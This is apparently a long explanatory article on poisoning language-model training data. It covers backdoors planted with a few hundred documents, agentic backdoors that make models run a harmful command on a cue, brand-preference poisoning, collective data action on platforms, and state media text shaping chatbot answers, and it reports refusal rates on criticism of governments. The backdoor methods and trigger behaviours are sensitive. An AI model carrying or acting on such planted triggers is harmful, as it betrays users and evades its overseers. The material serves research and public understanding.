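This does not explain the runs in which only the amount of text changed. If planted documents had to reach a certain share of the text to change a model, a model of the same size trained on four times as much text would need four times as many of them. The smaller models needed about the same number.

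Going by the mixture formula, the reason may be that no other text contains the rare phrase, so only the planted documents influence what the model learns to write after it, however small their share of the data. The model then needs only enough examples to learn the pattern. But nobody else had written about the people Gu and colleagues invented either, so a lack of competing answers can't be the whole explanation.

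The remaining difference is how much the model has to store. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models can hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so their model with 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million bits. If the five facts about each person take 50 bits, the 320,000 biographies take 16 million bits, or 11% of that capacity. To store them, the model would have to lose a good deal of what it had learned from web pages.

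A single rule, such as producing gibberish after a certain phrase, might take 1,000 bits to store. That is less than a millionth of the capacity of a model with 600 million parameters. Learning the rule also lowers the loss on all 250 documents, whereas learning one person's birth date doesn't help the model predict another's. If this explanation is right, someone who planted many thousands of phrases, each with its own unrelated response, should also run into a threshold.

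Experiments on memorisation are consistent with this. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, with individual texts appearing up to 256 times. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the insertions less well than models trained on 100 billion, so a fixed number of appearances had less effect in a larger dataset. The insertions came to about 80 million tokens, including repeats, and storing so many different texts takes far more capacity than storing one rule. Forgetting may also have contributed. Wei and colleagues found that models could forget inserted text that stopped appearing, and a longer training run leaves longer gaps between repetitions.

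There is also a theoretical reason to expect networks to learn rare cues easily. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) shows that, in a simplified classifier, a network that learns its own features can build a detector for the cue with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours, most of them simple, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They did not test whether the gibberish response would survive full post-training.

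Their other experiments suggest that later training can weaken planted behaviour considerably. When the model that switched to German continued training on ordinary text, the effect slowly faded. Fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers almost eliminated the effect. But that fine-tuning targeted the unwanted response directly. Developers do train against some responses in advance, such as helping with harmful requests, but they can't do this for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

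More complex behaviours seem to need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden use of a software tool in a model with 4 billion parameters. The model never learned the behaviour from fewer than 750 planted examples, even when the dataset was so small that 750 would have made up almost half of it. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The number of planted examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, but the share affected whether the behaviour stayed hidden. In 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many ordinary examples as planted ones, the model showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the cue.

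In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more fully whether planted behaviour survives post-training. They planted text in the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to make them run a harmful command when given a cue. They then used clean data to post-train the models as *agents*, systems that carry out tasks on a computer. The behaviour survived when the planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. In the strongest setting, where the cue was an ordinary-looking file path, the models produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13%, 52% and 93% of prompts, from smallest to largest. When the cue was a rare phrase, the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

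A share of 0.1% here means about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare phrase. That was a single run, and a run with 50,000 documents gave 0.8%, so the difference is probably due to chance. All the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of documents and their share of the data changed together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that 250 documents aren't always enough to change a model.

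None of these 2026 experiments used a model with more than 4 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether a few hundred documents would be enough to change a much larger model, but Hu and colleagues found that the effect grew with model size, which gives no reason to expect larger models to be more resistant.

### Influence on crowded and empty subjects

The mixture formula gives a rough idea of how much 250 documents can change a model's answer to a question. If all documents about the question are equally long and use similar wording, the 250 have all the influence when there are no others, half when there are 250 others, and 0.025% when there are a million others. In the last case, they can change the probability of an answer by at most 0.025 percentage points.

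A small group can largely determine a model's answers on a subject that nobody else covers, provided the model sees enough examples, but it has almost no effect on a subject that many others cover. Theorists have derived a bound on this influence for groups of users who coordinate their data. Someone can also have this influence without trying to manipulate the model, such as the only firm that publishes pages about an obscure machine part.

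Most real questions lie between these extremes. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one well-known company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the first company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text did so 52% to 55% of the time. The researchers trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the planted text's share of the training data can be converted into an approximate number of tokens.

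| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 points |

In these two models, similar numbers of planted tokens had similar effects even when their shares differed tenfold. The effects were less similar at other model sizes. About 600,000 tokens shifted a model with 150 million parameters by 16 points, and about 520,000 shifted one with 1.3 billion by 11. The companies are famous, but the web may contain few direct comparisons of the kind Graf and colleagues tested, such as which brand is better on rough country roads. The unpoisoned models scored just over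 50%, which suggests that there was little existing preference to overcome.

Clean fine-tuning removed most of this shift. At the highest planted share, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger models more likely to show the planted behaviour after post-training. The difference may arise because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations affects how a model answers ordinary questions about products, but those conversations contain nothing about a rare cue. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different training methods.

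Ordinary text as a whole is the most crowded case. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted training data worsens a model's predictions of clean text. The relative rise in perplexity approximately followed a power law:

relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than the backdoor studies because they wanted to measure overall damage. They kept the total amount of text the same within each comparison, so share and count rose together, and we can't tell from the law alone which one matters. The mixture formula implies that share should matter, not count, since the corrupted text competes with everything else the model learns from.

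An outsider's main obstacle may be getting chosen text into a developer's dataset at all, rather than the number of documents needed. Anthropic describes this as the harder task and points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

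## Users who coordinate their data to steer a model

Many online platforms train their models on what users upload, click and rate, so their users already contribute training data, whereas an outsider who wants to change a language model first has to get text into its training data. One user among millions has almost no effect on a platform's model, but a group of users who all change their data in the same way can have a large effect. Researchers call this coordination *algorithmic collective action*.

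People already try informally to coordinate their data to steer models. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, mention social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the ranking algorithm doesn't promote the originals.

The simplest option is to withhold data. *Data leverage* is the influence that users gain over a company by reducing, stopping, redirecting or altering the data they give it, and a *data strike* is when they stop giving it data. A small strike does little if the strikers are typical users. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10%, and the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples. If a random 1% of users leave, the error rate rises to about 10.05%. The strikers have more leverage if they supply most of the examples of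 some kind of input, because the model then has few other examples of that kind to learn from.

### The bound on success

A group can steer a model much more by changing its data than by withholding it. Suppose some freelancers on a job platform put an unusual symbol in their résumés and label themselves "software developer", so that the platform's model will learn to give that label to anyone with the symbol. Hardt and colleagues call this *planting a signal*. They measure success, S, as the probability that the model gives the target label to a random person from the ordinary population after the signal is added to that person's data.

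Success depends on four quantities, including α, the fraction of the population that belongs to the group, and ξ, the fraction of everyone else's data that already carries the signal.

The third, Δ, measures how strongly everyone else's data favour a label other than the target. For each input with the signal, the probability of the target label in those data is subtracted from the probability of the most likely label. Δ in the bound is the largest of these differences. It is 0 if the target label is already the most likely one for every such input, and 1 if, for some such input, everyone else's data always give the same other label.

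The fourth, ε, measures how far the model is from optimal. An optimal model always predicts the most likely label in the combined data. A model with a positive ε may base its predictions on probabilities that are off by up to ε.

Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, state the bound of Hardt and colleagues as

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × ((1 − ε) × Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)

Other papers treat ε differently. For an optimal model ε is 0, and the bound becomes

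S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ

The proof for an optimal model compares two weights at each input that carries the signal. The weight for the target label is α times the input's frequency in the group's data, because all of the group's examples have that label. The weight against it, from the rest of the population, is at most (1 − α) × Δ times the input's frequency in their data. The model predicts the target label wherever the weight for it is larger.

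Dividing the opposition by the support gives a ratio for each input. The group can fail only where this ratio is at least 1, so the fraction of failures can't be larger than the average ratio. For example, if a quarter of the inputs have ratios of 1 or more, the average is at least a quarter. The average weights each input by its frequency in the group's data, which cancels the same frequency in the ratio's denominator. The other population's frequencies add up to ξ, which leaves ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ.

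This table gives the guaranteed success against the strongest opposition (Δ = 1) for an optimal model.

| Group's share of users | Signal in 0.01% of other data | Signal in 0.1% of other data | Signal in 1% of other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | none |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 1% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

A group that makes up 1% of users is almost certain to succeed with a signal that one in 10,000 other people use, but has almost no guarantee of success if one in 100 use it.

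A group can succeed even when its guarantee is low. Suppose a platform has 10,000 users, including 100 members of the group and 99 outsiders who happen to use the symbol. If all 199 résumés were otherwise identical, the target label would win by 100 to 99 and the group would succeed every time. But if the members' résumés all differ, and each outsider has the same résumé as a different member, the group ties on 99 résumés and is sure of winning on only one. The guarantee is low because it has to cover this second case.

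Users often can't change their labels, for instance because the platform assigns them. Members who already have the target label can still add the signal. In this case, success also depends on p, the lowest probability of the target label for any input in the original data. With an optimal model, the bound that Karan and colleagues give becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(p × α)) × ξ

If the group contributes 1% of the data and its signal appears in 0.01% of the rest, this guarantees a success rate of 91% when p is 10%, but only 1% when p is 1%.

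A group can also try to make the model ignore something, such as the length of a video. Members then give each example the label that is most likely given its other features. Hardt and colleagues show that the less the length affects the label in the original data, the smaller the group needs to be.

### Résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues used 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform to test planting a signal. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of the résumés to predict which of ten computing skills each person had. The signal was a small dash that no other résumé contained, inserted every 20 words. After training, they added it to all the test résumés and counted how often the model predicted the target skill. They trained the model more than 2,000 times.

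When members could change both their text and their labels, the group consistently succeeded with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only their text, the group needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label. That was 1% of the whole dataset for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. Even then, the group could not reliably make the target skill the model's top prediction.

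Hardt and colleagues suspected that p was too low for that, since many résumés clearly indicate another skill. When they replaced some of the labels with random ones, every skill became at least possible for every résumé, and the group's success with the top prediction rose sharply. More training also helped the group, but the spacing of the dashes made little difference.

These results broadly match the theory, but the theory doesn't explain the number 125. Nobody else used the dash, so ξ was 0, and the bound guarantees complete success against an optimal model for a group of any size. But a real model needs enough examples to learn the pattern. The experiment used one dataset size, so it can't show whether the group needed a certain share or a certain number of résumés. When Souly and colleagues planted examples in fine-tuning data, the number mattered far more than the share. If the same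 holds here, about a hundred members might be enough on a much larger platform.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes that users coordinate to get emerging artists recommended more often on streaming platforms. He and Celestine Mendler-Dünner developed a method in which fans reorder their playlists to promote a song. Fans may be better placed than freelancers to influence a model, because a recommender that predicts the next song takes both its inputs and its answers from the playlist. A fan who moves a song changes which songs come before it, and so which inputs it is the answer to. By the logic of the bound, the new song should be easiest to promote after songs that few other playlists contain. But few listeners will be playing those songs, so the artist may gain only a small audience.

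### Rival groups and careless members

The original theory has one group whose members all follow the instructions. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend it to several groups. For an optimal model, their bound for a group of size α is

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − A)/α) × ξ × Δ − (R/α) × v

A is the combined size of all groups, R is the combined size of the groups with a different target label, and v is the largest fraction of another group's data that carries this group's signal.

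Suppose two groups, each with 1% of users, want different labels, each signal occurs in 0.01% of ordinary data, and 5% of each group's data carries the other's signal. The guarantee for each group falls from 99% to 94%. If one group grows to 5% of users, the guarantee for the smaller one falls to about 74%. If two groups of 1% choose the same signal but different labels, all of each group's data carries the other's signal, and neither has any guarantee. Groups that want the same label don't reduce each other's guarantees, whatever signals they use.

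Members who make mistakes can affect a group's success much as a rival group does. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting the right one in the wrong places. In some cases, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and 10% of its members making mistakes did better than a group with 0.5% of the data and 40% making mistakes. The larger group still had more members who followed the instructions (0.3% of the data compared with 0.225%), so it would have done better without the members who made mistakes.

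### Predicting success in advance

Members may take a risk by altering their data, so they would like to know beforehand whether the plan will work. They can't calculate the bound because ξ and Δ depend on other people's data, which they can't see. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how members can estimate these quantities by pooling their original data, assuming they are a random sample of users. The resulting guarantee includes a margin for sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of members. A group of 1% of a platform's users can therefore predict its success more accurately on a large platform than on a small one, and Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

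These guarantees can be very cautious. If a group of 1% uses a single signal that no member's original data contains, and each estimate is allowed a 0.1% chance of error, Gauthier and colleagues' formula gives no guarantee against an optimal model until the group has about 170,000 members. Hardt and colleagues needed about a hundred résumés to succeed. Part of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Gauthier and colleagues use for simplicity and which is loose for rare events. They note that sharper inequalities would fit into the same method. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) covers the case of several groups.

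### Free-riding

Anyone can copy the symbol once the model has learned it, so there is little reason to join the group and do the work. Hardt and colleagues describe this with a simple model from economics. A member gains S(α) but pays a cost c, while a non-member gets a fraction γ of the benefit for free. Joining is worthwhile only if

S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half of the benefit, people have a reason to join once success passes 40%. The group then sustains itself, so a union or other sponsor might only need to pay people to join until that point. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the threshold is 200%, so joining is never worthwhile. The résumé symbol looks closer to the second case.

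Outsiders can also weaken the signal if they copy the symbol before the platform next trains its model but keep their real labels, because this raises ξ. For a group of 1%, an increase in ξ from 0.01% to 1% reduces the guarantee from 99% to 1%.

How much a successful group gains depends on what the platform does with its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, calculate that if being promoted by the platform raises a seller's revenue by a fixed amount, members gain at least S(α) times that amount on average. But the amount may not stay fixed. If everyone with a dash in their résumé appears to be a software developer, clients will stop trusting the label, and real software developers will lose out too.

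Hardt and colleagues describe collective action as legitimate and "decidedly not adversarial", because users and the platform are each pursuing their own interests. Technically, though, the résumé strategy is a backdoor, and in the version where members change their labels, they may be claiming skills they don't have. This makes the strategy harder to defend than fans reordering their own playlists.

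### What the platform can do

The platform controls training, so it can filter the group's data or give it less weight. If it reduces the weight of the group's examples by a factor of 100, the guarantee for a group of 1% with a signal found in 0.01% of other data falls from 99% to 1%. The platform first has to identify those examples, but the group needs a rare signal, which is also easier to find. A platform that standardised the punctuation in every résumé would have deleted the dash without looking for a group, though a faint watermark in a video would be harder to remove.

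Some training methods change a group's influence as a side effect. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that a group's effective size depends heavily on the learning algorithm. One method they studied tries to reduce the error on whichever part of the data the model handles worst, so it could give a small group extra weight if the model has trouble fitting the group's examples.

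*Differential privacy* usually makes it harder for a group to steer a model, because it limits how much any one person's data can change the finished model. During training, the platform caps the effect of each example on the parameters and adds random noise. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested this on the résumés, two image collections and a bank's marketing records. On all four, stricter privacy meant that a group needed more members to succeed. It also made the platform's model less accurate, which a company would have to accept if it used privacy to keep groups out. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that any company uses privacy this way.

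Training a model with differential privacy means a group needs more members to steer it, but doesn't rule out success. At a strict setting, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7 (apart from a small allowance for failure). For 100 people acting together, the limit is about 2.7 to the power of 100, which is too large to constrain them in practice. Differential privacy also benefits the group's members by making them harder to identify from the model.

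### How far this applies to chatbots

In these experiments DistilBERT, a language model, chose labels for résumés and did not write text, so the results don't directly show what users could do to a chatbot. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo is closer to that case, since fewer than a hundred examples changed how the model replied after a trigger phrase. However, the researchers, not users, put those examples into the training set.

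A chatbot's users can't guarantee that their conversations enter the training set, because the developer decides which ones to use, if any. If the developer picks one conversation in 1,000 at random, the group's share stays about the same on average, so the bound hardly changes. But if the model needs 100 examples to learn the pattern, the group has to produce about 100,000 conversations. A developer that selects conversations for quality may reject nearly all of the group's.

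Users also write only half of a conversation, and the chatbot writes the answers. This puts them in a similar position to freelancers who can't change their labels, although users can influence training by rating answers. People who publish web pages have more control because they write both the question and the answer.

A planted signal helps only people who use it, but a group with a cause usually wants to change the answers that everyone gets to an ordinary question. The signal is then the question itself, and ξ is the share of other text that discusses it. If all of that text gives the same answer, the group is guaranteed to change the model's answer only if it writes more about the question than everyone else combined. It needs to write much less when opinion is almost evenly divided, since a few more documents can change the most likely answer.

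## State-coordinated news in the training data of chatbots

A government that scripts its newspapers and censors its critics may produce nearly as much text as everyone else combined, at least about its own politics and in its own language. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of whether such text changes chatbots' answers. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

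They use the term *state-coordinated media* for news that a government has scripted or selected. Their Chinese examples come from 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and from 198,872 articles on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

### State text in an open web collection

Companies keep the training data of commercial chatbots secret, so Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, a public collection that developers use to train language models. Its text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for five-word sequences that also occur in the state-coordinated articles, and counted a document as a match if the overlap was large enough. Two research assistants read a sample of matched documents and articles just above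 this threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24% and was highest for those that mention plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

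Under the mixture formula, a source's influence on an answer depends on its share of the text about that question. Suppose all documents about plenums are equally long, the 24% that matched all give the official answer to some question, and the rest are evenly split. Documents giving the official answer then make up 62% of the text (24% plus half of the remaining 76%). If only 1.64% of the documents matched, the figure would be just under 51%.

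The real effect could be smaller, because most of the matched pages share only some passages with a state-coordinated article. It could also be larger, because censorship affects the other 76% too and the two collections contain only part of what the state publishes. Match rates were consistently higher when Waight and colleagues instead used articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the state television news.

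They also report finding about 41 times as many matched documents as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since it counts state text copied to any website but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia passages in the same way, the ratio was about 12.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. Official phrases seem to spread mainly because other people copy them or write in the same standard language.

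### Why official text is easy to collect

State-owned outlets often publish without a paywall because they don't face the financial pressure that has shrunk much of the press in democracies. Many independent newspapers charge readers, and some are trying to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. The New York Times has sued over this. Waight and colleagues argue that web collections therefore tend to contain more state news than independent news. They don't measure how much of the imbalance comes from paywalls, but it seems right that paywalls contribute to it. A newspaper that protects its articles from unpaid use also reduces its influence on the models.

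The way a website is built also affects whether its content reaches training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, the research lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media content through many websites. These websites load article text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so its archive contains only empty pages for the articles. Press releases on the same sites didn't need JavaScript, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, could reproduce one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word.

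### Signs of state text in commercial models

CulturaX gives only indirect evidence of what commercial models trained on, so Waight and colleagues also tested whether such models had memorised state-coordinated text. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished that text from the rest of CulturaX, and another 1,000 typical of the rest. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and checked whether it produced something very close to the second half.

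Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a share as for the ordinary phrases. The state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, which is evidence against the explanation that political slogans are just easy to guess. In CulturaX, 6% of the state openings had only one continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings.

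The models could have learned these phrases from any of the sites that copy them, so the result doesn't prove that a developer used the original articles. Models also reproduced some three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely reprinted scripted articles, which is better evidence that a developer did.

By the time the paper came out, the companies had retired most of the models in it, so the researchers repeated several of the studies on models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Messing (2026), one of the team, reports that the newer models memorised far more of the state phrases. Some of this increase may come from a change in method, because only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website. But the new instruction can't explain why these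 models still completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones, since it was used for both sets.

### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether state-coordinated text changes answers, Waight and colleagues added it to a model that had seen almost none. They chose Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text:

- articles that the government had scripted
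- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that had little or no overlap with the state-coordinated articles

The researchers then fine-tuned every version on the same instructions, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions in Chinese about China with those of a base model that had received only the fine-tuning.

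After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent. The researchers asked each version trained on 64,000 examples whether China is an autocracy.

| Added text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
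| Ordinary web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |

The two sets of newspaper articles covered similar subjects in the same years, so their effects probably differ because of how the articles were written. The topic categories were broad, though, and some differences in subject remained. The effect of the ordinary web pages suggests that Chinese text in general, even without recognisable scripts, is more favourable to the government than what the base model had learned.

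The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, and it gave similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. But the 80% figure doesn't measure the size of the effect in a commercial model. In one version, scripted news made up all of the added text rather than a small share of a huge collection. It also came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to be more affected by recent examples. The effect weakened when the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, so post-training in the language of the questions may reduce it.

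### How influence spreads between languages

By the mixture formula, Chinese news should mainly affect answers to questions in Chinese, but some of its influence may carry over to other languages.

Waight and colleagues asked the model trained on scripted news the same questions in other languages. The effect was strong in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and weaker in Korean. English answers also became more favourable, but less so than Chinese ones. Shared tokens therefore seem to help the effect spread, although languages that share tokens may also resemble each other in other ways.

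If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that both were in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which language the prompt had been in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

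In a larger test with 828 questions about six countries, language models judged the answers. On questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in most comparisons for every model.

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

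The questions so far came from the researchers, and some were blunt, such as whether a leader was a dictator. They therefore repeated the test with 822 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all about Xi or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in their ChatGPT dataset concerned Chinese politics. About half of those were requests to write something, such as a school essay, so a slant in the answers could end up in documents that other people read.

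The newer models showed the same gap. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, *Model Audit* gives a figure of only 59%, because the model's English answers are already very favourable to China. In *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models in the same language, DeepSeek was the most pro-China of nine. A gap between languages therefore can't measure a slant that is equally strong in both. DeepSeek's slant also doesn't have to come from web text, since the Chinese government regulates the company directly.

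### Press freedom in 37 countries

A government has more influence over the text in its language if few people elsewhere write in it. Cuba's state newspapers compete with the Spanish-language press of many other countries, whereas Turkmenistan's have much less competition in Turkmen. In their last study, Waight and colleagues therefore chose 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked roughly 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English.

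The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its government and leaders when answering in its own language rather than in English. In the freest countries, there was little difference or the local-language answers were more critical. Across the 37 countries and China, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and the gap between languages for the newer models.

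This pattern could arise if models were more positive in some languages, whatever the subject. To check, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern generally did not appear. It did appear when they compared answers with Spanish instead of English, and in three of the four models when they used Chinese. Several other measures of media freedom and censorship gave similar results.

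These checks make a general difference in tone an unlikely explanation, but they can't isolate press freedom as the cause. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from others in wealth and in how much online text exists in their languages. People there may praise their government out of fear or real approval, and the models would learn from that too.

### Other explanations for the gap

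Patriotism could explain part of the Chinese result, since many people write favourably about their own country without any script. The Llama experiment partly supports this explanation, because ordinary Chinese web pages also shifted the answers. Waight and colleagues reply that scripted news shifted the answers more than unscripted state-controlled news did. That is good evidence that scripts have an effect of their own, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in commercial models is due to scripts.

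Translation could also distort the comparison, for instance by making criticism sound milder. The researchers showed each pair of answers to judges in both languages, so each answer was translated in half of the comparisons. The near-even result for questions about other countries also counts against a general translation effect. To check the model judges, the researchers corrected the estimates using human ratings of a sample, and the estimates changed little.

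Post-training is harder to rule out because companies disclose little about it. A developer might have done less post-training in Chinese than in English, or made its model more cautious about certain governments. Research by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, suggests that such caution exists. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the board, working from Australia, asked ten models for material criticising various governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones.

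Favourable news in the training data does not obviously explain these refusals. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning cited laws against insulting the monarchy or other criminal restrictions in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers' choices probably matter a good deal.

However, refusals don't explain the language gap. In the original audits, a refusal usually lost to a full answer, which could have affected the results. But the gap remained for the newer models when the researchers excluded every question that a model had refused in either language.

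Waight and colleagues accept that no single study settles the matter and argue that influence through training data best explains all six. Their argument seems to support the existence of an effect in commercial models but not any estimate of its size, because nobody outside the companies can train such a model without state-coordinated text and compare the two. The researchers add in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence these models. The text may have had its effect just because it was plentiful, consistently worded and free. Developers could remove the language gap by automatically translating every question into English, but the state text would remain in the training data.

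### Training data or search results

A chatbot can also repeat propaganda that it finds by searching the web. It adds passages from the search results to its prompt and bases its answer on them, so a new page can affect answers without further training. Journalists often confuse this with influence through training, as happened in coverage of the Pravda network.

Pravda is a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they publish no original articles, only content collected from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of answers, rejected them in 48% and gave no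 real answer in the rest. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles.

NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests search results. But Meduza's report (2025) was headlined *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*. The audit could not establish that the claims were in the training data, because a false answer alone doesn't show whether a chatbot got the claim from training or from search.

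Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly while questioning the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

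The 34 answers that cited Pravda all came from narrow questions that closely matched its stories. Fourteen answered NewsGuard's questions, and 20 answered questions about details that only Pravda had covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to *data voids*, subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources, rather than to "LLM grooming", the deliberate planting of text to influence models. They argue that if grooming worked, chatbots would cite Pravda on many kinds of question.

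That last step is doubtful, because planted text should have the most influence where little else exists, in search results as well as in training data. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots would therefore do best to fill such gaps. Data voids can explain why Pravda's pages appeared for these questions whether or not its operators intended this. Alyukov and colleagues themselves note that someone can create a void artificially. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, also blames such gaps in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

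The two sides disagree more clearly about how common the problem is. Both audits mainly used questions about known false claims, so neither 5% nor 34% is an estimate for ordinary use. The 5% figure also comes from only 13 questions, all asked in English on a single day.

DFRLab looked for evidence that articles from the Pravda network influence chatbots through their training data. Common Crawl had archived only 37 of the network's English-language articles by November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. The network makes its articles easy to collect by allowing crawlers and giving them a list of its pages. DFRLab could not test whether Llama 3.1 405B had learned from the articles, because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

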